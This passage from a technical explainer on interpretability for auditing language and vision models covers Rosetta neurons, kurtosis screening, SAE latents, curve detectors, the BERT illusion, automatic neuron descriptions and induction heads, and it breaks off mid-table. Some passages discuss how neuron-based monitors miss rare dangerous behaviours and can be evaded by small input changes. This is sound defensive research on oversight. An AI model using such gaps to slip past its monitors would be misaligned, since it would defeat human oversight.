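The number of matches grows more slowly than the number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern between different families of language models with up to about 30 billion parameters, and in vision models with up to 5 billion. In each case, the number of Rosetta neurons was close to $c\,x^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is the number of neurons, $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so they make up a 60% smaller share of the total. When the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer corresponded to the same text, only 20 to 100 matches remained and the trend disappeared.

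Their explanation treats clean neurons as a limited resource. Rank the features by importance, meaning how much each one helps to reduce the model's error, and suppose that the feature of rank $r$ has importance $w_r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. Let $s_r$ measure how strongly feature $r$ stands out from the other features in its best neuron. The network then solves

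$$\max \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that a feature that already stands out gains little from standing out more. At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is the same for all of them. This gives

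$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

and zero for every less important feature. Adding up $s_r$ gives a total that grows roughly as $r_0^{\beta}$. Since the total can't exceed $\kappa N$, the cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features above any fixed standard of cleanness. Exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to a $\beta$ between 2 and about 1.4.

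If $\beta = 2$, for example, a model with four times as many neurons has twice as many clean features, so their share of all neurons halves. For a feature that was already clean, $1 + s_r$ becomes four times as large. Larger models should therefore have cleaner Rosetta neurons, but mixed neurons should make up a growing majority.

The argument assumes the power law for importance and doesn't derive the allocation from how training works, so it is plausible but not established. If it is right, a dangerous behaviour that is rare in the training data could rank far too low to get a clean neuron, because importance here means usefulness for prediction, not danger. That would be a problem for some audits. The study also covered only language models that had not gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves towards users.

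Single neurons can be very good detectors, though. Dravid and colleagues used one Rosetta neuron from a model with 6.9 billion parameters to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06. The test was easier because the researchers selected as much code as there was JavaScript in the collection, so they didn't have to choose a threshold without knowing how common the target was.

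### Screening neurons by the words they promote

To test whether Rosetta neurons become more selective, Dravid and colleagues used a measure that requires only the weights and works on thousands of neurons. Comparing the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream with the unembedding matrix gives one number for every token in the vocabulary, which shows how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses that token. The kurtosis of these numbers measures whether the neuron acts on a few tokens or weakly on all of them.

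Kurtosis is calculated with the same formula as for the outliers in the residual stream, but over tokens instead of coordinates. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a neuron's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The kurtosis is then 3. If 50 of the tokens, say the names of cities, score 10 instead, the kurtosis rises to about 11, although 99.9% of the scores haven't changed. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the kurtosis, because the output vector and the unembedding rotate together.

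By this measure, Rosetta neurons in the Pythia models became more selective as the models grew, while the average for other neurons stayed close to that of a normal distribution. For vision models, which have no vocabulary, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most strongly and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. As the models grew, the share of neurons that passed rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. Both results fit the capacity argument, but both measures are partial. The vision test considers only the strongest activations, and the Pythia measure describes what a neuron promotes, which may not be what activates it.

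Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, checked how well kurtosis picks out neurons that other researchers had linked to a single concept. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

Kurtosis is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, but not for deciding that a neuron is dedicated. Suppose 100 of a layer's 10,000 neurons are dedicated to one concept, and an auditor keeps the 10% with the highest kurtosis. On the Llama figure, the shortlist of 1,000 contains about 50 of the dedicated neurons and misses the rest, so about 95% of the neurons on it are not dedicated. The true proportion of dedicated neurons is unknown, so a real shortlist could be better or worse.

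The test is also somewhat circular, because the known concept neurons stood out partly because of clear patterns in the same vocabulary scores. A neuron could detect a context very well and still have low kurtosis if it influences the output only through later layers. The signal is strongest in the middle and late layers, so a low score in an early layer is even weaker evidence that a neuron is a poor detector.

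Avrahamy and colleagues also used kurtosis to split mixed neurons into components. Their method searches for high-kurtosis directions close to a neuron's weight vector and treats each one as a component. A language model then described each component and wrote texts to match the description. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the texts for 71% of the descriptions activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated texts did, compared with at most 49% for descriptions based on SAE latents. The neurons were chosen at random, so a typical neuron may well contain several recognisable parts even if it isn't dedicated to any of them.

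### What SAE latents gain and lose

An auditor might prefer SAE latents if most neurons are mixed. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compares these latents with raw units in DINOv2, a vision transformer. The raw units were the 768 outputs of an MLP layer, which have no natural axes, so the comparison probably makes raw units look worse than a test of the layer's neurons would.

In the table below, coherence measures how similar the 100 images that most activate a unit are in the model's own representation. The next column gives the correlation between a unit's activations on new images and a prediction based on a single concept. Fidelity is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the original activations that the method reproduces. Accuracy is how often the model classifies images correctly when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. All the numbers are percentages.

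| Units | Coherence | Prediction from one concept | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100 | 84.3 |
| Vanilla SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 47.8 | 77.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 99.97 | 84.3 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8 | 81.3 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3 | 82.9 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100 | 84.3 |

The better SAEs are far more coherent than the raw outputs, but two of the SAEs are less coherent than the raw outputs. Even the best latents have a correlation of only about 0.33 with a single concept. The coherent SAEs also lose 10% to 15% of the variation. The lower accuracy shows that the latents leave out something the model uses, which could include the auditor's target. Running the alarm doesn't itself lower the model's accuracy, because an auditor who only reads the latents doesn't alter the model.

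DUNE, the method that Bağcı and colleagues propose, avoids this loss. For each output, it records which of the layer's neurons contributed to the strongest activations, groups similar patterns of contributions, and divides the output's weights among several subunits that add up exactly to the original. In one run, it split 673 of the 768 outputs and found nothing to separate in the other 95. This roughly indicates how few outputs are dedicated to one thing, though the count depends on the grouping algorithm's settings. The results for language models were less clear. In a small Gemma model, some SAEs beat DUNE on three of four measures of interpretability.

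### When a mixed neuron is a word detector

The number of neurons classed as polysemantic depends on what counts as one thing. A metric that compares meanings would class a neuron as polysemantic if it is active on both "the bank approved the loan" and "the bank of the river". But the neuron may just detect the word "bank", before the network has distinguished between its meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this matters.

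They took 407 words with several meanings and compared how similar the MLP activations were for pairs of sentences. The two sentences could share a word, a meaning, both or neither. The difference between the two middle cases, relative to the full range, gives the lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M(\text{same word, different meaning}) - M(\text{different word, same meaning})}{M(\text{same word, same meaning}) - M(\text{different word, different meaning})}$$

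where $M$ is the average similarity. A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. The ratio was positive in all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, so the later layers depended less on the word itself.

Confusion between words and their meanings explains why some neurons are labeled polysemantic but, on present evidence, not most of them. For neurons that a standard metric had flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word, though this figure covers only inputs containing words with several meanings. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the metric, they reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, leaving about nine in ten still classed as polysemantic. They call the reclassified share a conservative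 lower bound because the correction considers only the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

SAEs have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words didn't distinguish between their meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a latent that responds to 232 words with several meanings and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They interpret it as a detector of word forms, but a latent active on nearly half of all inputs doesn't seem dedicated to anything.

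Less than 1% of neurons separate the meanings of a word. Ablating neurons that responded more strongly to one meaning raised GPT-2's prediction error mainly on sentences with that meaning, while ablating neurons that responded similarly to both had little effect on either kind of sentence. A neuron that detects one word can be as misleading as a polysemantic one when used as an alarm. For instance, an auditor who wants to detect threats of violence should test a candidate neuron on "kill the process" as well as "kill the hostage", because a detector of the word "kill" will look perfect on a sample that contains only sentences of the second kind.

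## Establishing what a neuron responds to: curve detectors

Trying a supposed threat detector on "kill the process" tests one alternative explanation of what activates it. Most neurons have several such explanations, and different tests rule out different ones. Researchers have run as many tests on few neurons other than the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the vision model that the Distill articles set out to explain neuron by neuron. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They spent months on the details and did most of their work with photographs on a single neuron, 3b:379.

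A neuron's name gives its layer and number. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position of a grid over the image. The activation at each position depends on the surrounding patch of the image. Layer 3b has ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation, and they respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. InceptionV1's developers trained it only to sort photographs into categories, so the curve detectors are a by-product.

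The team claimed that curves themselves activate these neurons, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. It also claimed that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, which is part of the coverage question, and that they have no second function, which is the selectivity question.

### Images built to activate the neuron

Feature visualisation means building an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how the activation $a(x)$ would change with each pixel of the image $x$, and adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

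$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. After many steps, the image shows what the neuron responds to most. For the curve detectors, the result was always an image of curves, even when the researchers added a term that favoured varied images. It also showed something they hadn't expected, which was that small lines at right angles to the curve raise the activation a little further.

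This test can rule out things that merely accompany the feature. Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so an auditor who looked only at photographs might call it a clock detector. In a generated image, every detail is there because it raised the activation. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* gives the example of neuron 4b:409, whose top photographs all show dog heads. Judging by the photographs alone, the neuron might have been detecting only snouts, or a fur texture found only on heads, but the generated image combined a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head.

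Feature visualisation shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, so a neuron that responds strongly to curves and weakly to something else could produce the same image as one that responds only to curves.

### Photographs from the whole range

To study weaker activations, the researchers sampled photographs at random from every level of activation. They also looked at the value before the ReLU, which shows how close an inactive neuron is to becoming active. For 3b:379, this value averages about −200 and is above zero in only 11% of cases. Positive values become exponentially rarer as they increase.

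Curves like the one in the generated image activated the neuron most strongly. Curves that were too flat or slightly rotated activated it weakly. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The neuron's response therefore changes gradually, and the researchers found no second kind of image among the weak activations.

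Photographs alone still can't show which part of a patch is responsible, because the activation is one number for the whole patch. For this the researchers used attribution, which divides the activation among the neurons of the previous layer. If $z$ is the value before the ReLU, then

$$z = b + \sum_j w_j a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in layer 3a (at a given position), $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The product $w_j a_j$ is that neuron's contribution. The researchers then applied feature visualisation to the neurons that had contributed, which produced a picture of what mattered in each photograph. In the photographs of clocks and other objects, the curves were responsible for the activation.

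The sum is slightly inexact because, as Olah and colleagues note, their combined weights ignore a ReLU in an intermediate step between the two layers. If the intermediate value is −2 and the next weight is 3, the combined weights give a contribution of −6, but in the network the ReLU turns the −2 into zero, so the contribution is zero. This probably matters little for the main result, because the other tests agree with it, but an auditor shouldn't rely on this kind of attribution alone.

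### Labelling without seeing the activations

All of these tests leave a person to decide whether a picture contains a curve, and someone who knows the neuron is active may be too generous. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, therefore sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He used four classes:

- Curve: a curve at about the neuron's orientation, across most of the image's width.
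- Imperfect curve: a similar curve with a clear defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in it.
- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.
- Unrelated: no curve.

The sample included a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so it contained many images with strong activations even though these are rare. The four classes separated cleanly by activation, and the images with strong activations reliably showed curves.

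However, many images that activated the neuron had the label "unrelated". When the researchers applied attribution to these images, they found subtle curves in many of them. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because, after hundreds of images, he was seeing afterimages. The researchers concluded that the neuron was better than a person at detecting curves in these cases. That may be right, but they weren't blind to the neuron's activity when they rechecked the images. They were looking for a reason it was active, and the attribution pictures came from the same neurons that had activated it.

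### Why the neuron's recall is unknown

The researchers also weighted the labels by how often each activation occurs. Strong activations were so rare that they were invisible on the graph, and the neuron was weakly active or silent for most of the images labelled as curves. This is the most important result for monitoring because, on these figures, an alarm set to go off at a strong activation would usually be right but would miss most curves.

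The researchers chose not to publish a precision-recall curve, which shows how precision and recall change with the threshold. They argued that because clear curves are rare in images and the labels contain errors, the recall estimate would mostly reflect labeling errors.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a share $p$ of images contains a curve, and the labeller gets each image wrong with probability $e$. Even a perfect detector would then have a measured recall of only

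$$\frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e) + (1-p)e}$$

because the images wrongly labelled as curves count as misses. For the higher error rate in the table below, I use a figure from Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

 Their paid online raters mislabelled about 13% of images, even for clear concepts such as "lizard".

| Share of images with a curve | Measured recall, 1% of labels wrong | Measured recall, 13% of labels wrong |
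|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 43% |
| 1% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.7% |

Cammarata was probably more careful than a paid rater, but subtle curves are harder to judge than lizards. If clear curves are rare, even a 1% error rate could produce the pattern he found.

But a poor detector could also have produced this result. Suppose the neuron is silent on 90% of patches and strongly active on 0.1%, and that the label "curve" applies to 1% of the silent patches and 90% of the strong ones. The silent patches labelled as curves then outnumber the strong patches with that label by ten to one. Recall is excellent if that 1% consists of wrong labels, and terrible if it consists of missed curves. A sample of 800 images is too small to settle this. If 50 of them came from the silent range, there would be a 60% chance that none of the 50 had the label.

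Using attribution to re-examine images doesn't help estimate recall either, because those images were ones labeled as having no curve where the neuron was active. To estimate recall, someone would have to re-examine images labeled "curve" where the neuron was inactive.

The researchers also offered a different measure, which weights each activation by its size. The neuron's average activation is

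$$E[a] = \int a\,p(a)\,da$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the activation $a$ occurs. Curves and imperfect curves contribute 55% of this total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. The measure is a reasonable guide to how much curves matter to the neuron's effect on later layers. It can't reveal missed curves, though, because an image on which the neuron is silent contributes zero whatever it contains.

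Better estimates have since become practical. Oikarinen and colleagues chose images for labelling with importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and gives them less weight to compensate, so an image that is ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. They judged how informative an image was by combining the neuron's activation with a guess from an image model that takes little compute. The method cut the number of labels they needed by a factor of about 30.

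They also combined several raters' answers with Bayes' rule. If 1% of images contain the concept and raters are wrong 13% of the time, one "yes" means a 6% chance that the concept is present. Two "yes" answers raise this to 31%, and three raise it to 75%. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which seems doubtful for faint curves that everyone finds hard to see. An image that both the neuron and the low-compute model miss will rarely enter the sample, so an auditor still needs some images chosen without using either.

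### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Another way to avoid the labelling problem is to make images whose contents are already known. The researchers took photographs that activated one curve detector and rotated them step by step. As that detector's activation fell, the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. Each detector's tuning curve, which plots its activation against angle, was a single smooth bump. This is good evidence that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. If each responded to a different object that happened to contain a curve, their activations would be unlikely to rise and fall in such a regular sequence.

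Rotating a photograph can't change how tightly a line bends, so the researchers also drew curves from scratch. These simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and filling made little difference. They also responded partially to straight edges at the right orientation, which are curves with an infinite radius.

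That partial response suggested that any shape with the right orientation might activate the neurons. The researchers therefore drew angles and gradually rounded them into curves. The activation rose at each stage, so the neurons respond to curvature and not just orientation.

Drawn stimuli can mislead an auditor who uses them alone. Tested with drawings, neuron 4a:406 in the next layer looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

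But changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature that a person can barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers called the detectors fragile and found the same problem in other families of neurons, as early as the second layer. They varied only these two properties and expected worse failures if someone could change every pixel. An auditor therefore can't assume that a neuron with a smooth response to ordinary images will be hard to evade.

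### Rebuilding the neuron by hand

The remaining tests examine the weights. Curve detectors in 3b get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in 3a. The weights from a simpler detector with a similar orientation are positive at each point along the curve, so the later neuron sums the evidence for short pieces of the same curve. The weights from detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. When Olah and colleagues compared detectors for different orientations, the pattern of weights was nearly the same, but rotated. They also found later neurons that use the curve detectors to respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

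If this account is right, a person should be able to build a curve detector from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did so in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. Olah describes the result as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. On drawn curves, the artificial neurons responded much like the trained network's own across a range of radii and orientations, but they worked less well on varied colours and textures.

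The rebuilt circuit shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, but the original neuron may also do something else, because it has many small weights that the researchers don't understand. Olah and colleagues accept that their seven arguments can't rule out a rare second cause of activation. This hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters more to an auditor looking for rare behaviour.

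The work was also slow. Understanding the curve detectors took longer than the week or so the team had expected. At the time of his talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and they had studied most of those far less closely than 3b:379.

### Curves without a neuron of their own

Even a perfect understanding of all ten detectors would leave some curves unmonitored. The later measurements showed two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover, although *Zoom In* describes them as covering every orientation. The gaps exist partly because the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations.

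Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the model's first five layers and tested the latents with the same kind of drawn curves. Some latents closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations that had no dedicated neuron. So the model represents those curves too, but it spreads them over several neurons, as expected under superposition.

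Gorton also examined a double curve neuron, which responds to curves in two orientations. Of the three latents most associated with it, two each detected curves in one orientation, and the third responded to both. The third might have been a flaw in the SAE, so Gorton trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on active latents. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve latent fell, while the maximum activations of the single curve latents rose. This suggests that the neuron combines two separate features, though Gorton presents the work as an early report based on selected examples.

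The gaps are a different problem from poor recall on 3b:379. A neuron can be excellent at detecting its own version of a target even when no neuron detects other versions. Testing that neuron more thoroughly won't reveal these gaps, so the auditor has to list the versions that matter and check whether something in the model responds to each.

### When another dataset contradicts the first

The curve detectors passed their tests on photographs and drawings, two very different kinds of image. Many interpretations of language models, by contrast, rest on a single collection of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that relying on one collection can produce badly wrong interpretations.

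Researchers gave the language model BERT about 625,000 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten sentences from each source that most activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set of examples suggests a convincing account of what the neuron responds to, but these accounts contradict one another.

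The same thing happened with other neurons. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of BERT's final layer, not the MLP neurons of the earlier sections, and there is little reason to expect such a coordinate to have a meaning of its own. Annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets when the researchers chose random directions instead of coordinates, so a clear pattern among the top examples was no evidence that a coordinate was special. MLP neurons can mislead in a similar way, as the supposed detector of paper titles did.

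Bolukbasi and colleagues found three causes. First, each source occupies its own region of the model's activation space, so a simple classifier could tell the sources apart. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other, even if the direction means nothing. Third, people are good at finding patterns, though the number they report varies. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set on average and another 1.6.

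Mixing the sources wouldn't have solved the problem. For 62% of the pairs of sources, the top ten activations from one source were all higher than any from the other. A combined top-ten list for these pairs would show only one source's pattern and look consistent, so auditors should examine each source separately.

Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each source into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four sources. That is still far more than chance would produce across four sources, so some neurons do carry stable information, but most trends found in one source do not hold in all four.

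A useful test therefore needs more than new examples of the same kind. *Position* (2026) argues that an explanation should predict what happens when researchers change the data to keep the proposed cause but remove other possible causes. The drawn curves did this by keeping the curve and removing the clock.

### How well automatic descriptions do

Nobody can spend months on each of a large model's neurons, so researchers increasingly ask language models to describe them. They usually show a language model some inputs that activate a unit and ask what the inputs have in common. Many widely used descriptions are still based on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) says that Neuronpedia, a public collection of descriptions, probably obtained its original ones this way. A newer method, MaxAct*, randomly chooses 15 examples from a unit's 1,000 strongest activations,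 which gives more variety but still ignores weaker activations.

The results for vision neurons are poor. Oikarinen and colleagues used their cheaper labelling method to test five ways of describing 100 random neurons in each of two vision models. The average correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. A correlation of 0.19 means that the description accounts for less than 4% of the variation in activation, although labelling errors probably make this figure somewhat too low.

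The best method chose concepts from a fixed list but fitted them to the whole range of activations. Two methods that used large language models to write detailed descriptions scored only about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because these methods used only the strongest activations, which made the descriptions too specific.

Descriptions of SAE latents can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a latent that Neuronpedia describes as responding to instructions for web development. Texts written to fit this description didn't activate the latent at all, while texts based on a better description, which named the programming language Dart, produced high activations. Another latent was described as responding to third-person singular verbs but actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These two cases were selected, but an auditor can test a description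 of any unit by writing new texts from it, which is a strict test that takes little effort.

A failure on this test could also mean that the description is right but the unit has poor coverage. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* separates these two explanations by using new texts that imitate a latent's activating examples rather than a description. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. When people compared the texts that failed to activate a latent with its original examples, they judged 79% of the texts indistinguishable in content, close to the 83% for real examples. In preliminary trials, adding an automatically generated description to the instructions for writing the texts made them less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions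 were too general.

Testing methods have improved. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model writes a description from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A different model then tests the description on separate articles. The test includes random inactive examples and harder ones, in which a similar latent is active but the one under test is not. This method addresses several of the problems above. But the final score is an AUROC, which can stay high when a description is much too broad, and the separate articles may still be the same kind of text as those used to write the description.

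Even a good measure can mislead if the examples are poorly chosen. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures, they broadened each correct label by adding false positives until it covered twice as many inputs. The correlation should fall for these broadened labels, and it did for more than 99% of neurons when inputs were sampled evenly, but for only 60% when half the inputs were top examples and half were random. Some newer work, such as *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several language-model agents to describe polysemantic neurons, scores descriptions by correlation on held-out data, which is sound if that data covers the whole range of activations.

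A deeper problem is that nobody knows the correct description of most units. *DECODE* (2026) makes this point about SAE latents, where a bad result may come from the latent, the description or the score. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats finding a description as a kind of machine learning in reverse to derive guarantees about when a description can be trusted. Such guarantees normally assume that new inputs resemble the old ones, an assumption that failed in BERT.

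An auditor can at least check whether the procedure also finds meaning in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews evidence that SAEs find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. If a procedure gives equally convincing descriptions for a trained network and a random one, the descriptions aren't evidence of what training produced.

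### A checklist for one unit

1. Build or write inputs that activate the unit strongly, and see whether they all contain the same thing.
2. Sample real inputs from the whole activation range, including inactive ones, and keep different sources separate.
3. Trace which part of each input is responsible for the activation.
4. Ask at least two people to label inputs without seeing the activations, and re-examine disagreements in both directions.
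5. Make new positive cases and close negatives, changing one property at a time and including changes a person would barely notice.
6. Estimate recall on cases chosen without using the unit. Until then, don't treat an inactive unit as a sign of safety.
7. List the versions of the target that matter, and check that each one activates the unit or something else the auditor is monitoring.
8. Repeat the procedure on random directions or an untrained network.

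## Establishing what an attention head does: induction heads

Attention heads need tests of their own. Induction heads, probably the best-studied example, continue repeated text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears in a passage and the model later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021 in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Researchers understand how the simplest induction heads work and can find similar heads in most language models, but they still disagree about how much of a large model's behaviour depends on them.

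### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C D A and should predict B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism with three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the token after it. The stream at B now contains "preceded by A" as well as "B", and the stream at C contains "preceded by B".
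2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final A that matches any key containing "preceded by A". The key at B does, so most of the attention goes to B.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the final position, which raises the score of B as the next token.

The mechanism doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even for two tokens that never occurred together in training.

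A single head in the first layer can't do this. Its attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)$$

and in the first layer, $h_i$ and $h_j$ contain only the identity and position of each token. Now compare the sequences A B C D A and C B A D A. In the first, A was followed by B, so the head should attend to B. In the second, A was followed by D, so it should attend to D. But B, D and the final A are in the same positions in both sequences, so a first-layer head gives B the same score in both, and likewise D. The ratio of its attention weights on B and D is therefore also the same, and the head can't prefer B in one sequence and D in the other. It needs information about which token came before B, and an earlier head has to supply it.

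An auditor who monitors an induction head is therefore monitoring only half of a mechanism. If something disrupts the previous-token head, the induction head can stop responding to repeated text even though its own weights haven't changed. Monitoring the previous-token head wouldn't reveal repetition either, because that head does the same thing on all text.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a direct test of this account in a comment published with the paper. His team took two-layer models and replaced each head's attention weights with an idealised version. They compared the resulting change in prediction error with the change from removing the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered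 another 10%. This left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, even in a very small model.

Two heads can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position to the current token. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

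### Scoring a head on random tokens

To find induction heads, researchers usually show a model a sequence of random tokens that repeats. Ordinary text contains many clues to the next token, but in a repeated random sequence the only clue is the earlier copy. Like the drawn curves used to test neurons in InceptionV1, the repeated sequence is an artificial input that isolates the pattern being tested.

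The prefix-matching score, also called the induction score, is the average attention weight on the token that should come next. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a clear version for a sequence of $N$ tokens shown twice:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The second copy starts at position $N+1$ with a token that first occurred at position 1, so the head should attend to position 2, and so on through the sequence.

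For example, take A B C D A B C D, so $N = 4$, and suppose a head has these weights:

| Current token | Token after its first occurrence | Attention weight on it |
|---|---|---|
| A (position 5) | B (position 2) | 0.9 |
| B (position 6) | C (position 3) | 0.8 |
| C (position 7) | D (position 4) | 0.4 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.7. A head that spread its attention evenly would have weights of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 and a score of 0.17. Longer sequences separate the two kinds of head better. With 1,000 tokens repeated once, even attention gives a score below 0.001.

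*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98 out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

A high prefix-matching score shows where a head attends, but not what it does there. Olsson and colleagues therefore also required copying, meaning that the head raises the score of the token it attends to. They multiplied the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its effect on every token in the vocabulary, subtracted the average and set negative values to zero. The copying score is based on the attended token's share of what remains. If a head attends to B and the remaining values are 3 for B and 1 for C, B's share is 75%. They rescaled this share to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended one.

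Another version uses only the weights. A head's value and output matrices, combined with the embedding and unembedding, form a matrix that maps attended tokens to changes in next-token scores. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) measures copying from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of this kind of matrix:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

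A positive eigenvalue means attending to some combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the score is 1.

Many later studies use only the prefix-matching score. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why, citing an experiment in which researchers removed heads in order of their copying scores. The model's total copying ability declined almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent. The copying score is therefore poor at identifying induction heads. Without it, however, "induction head" in these studies refers only to an attention pattern, and the auditor still has to find out what effect the head has.

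### Six lines of evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues wanted to show more than that some heads repeat text. They proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it as

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average prediction errors on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The difference is positive if the model predicts better when it has more text to use.

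They studied 34 transformers and presented six lines of evidence, grading how well each supported the claim that induction heads do most of the work:

| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
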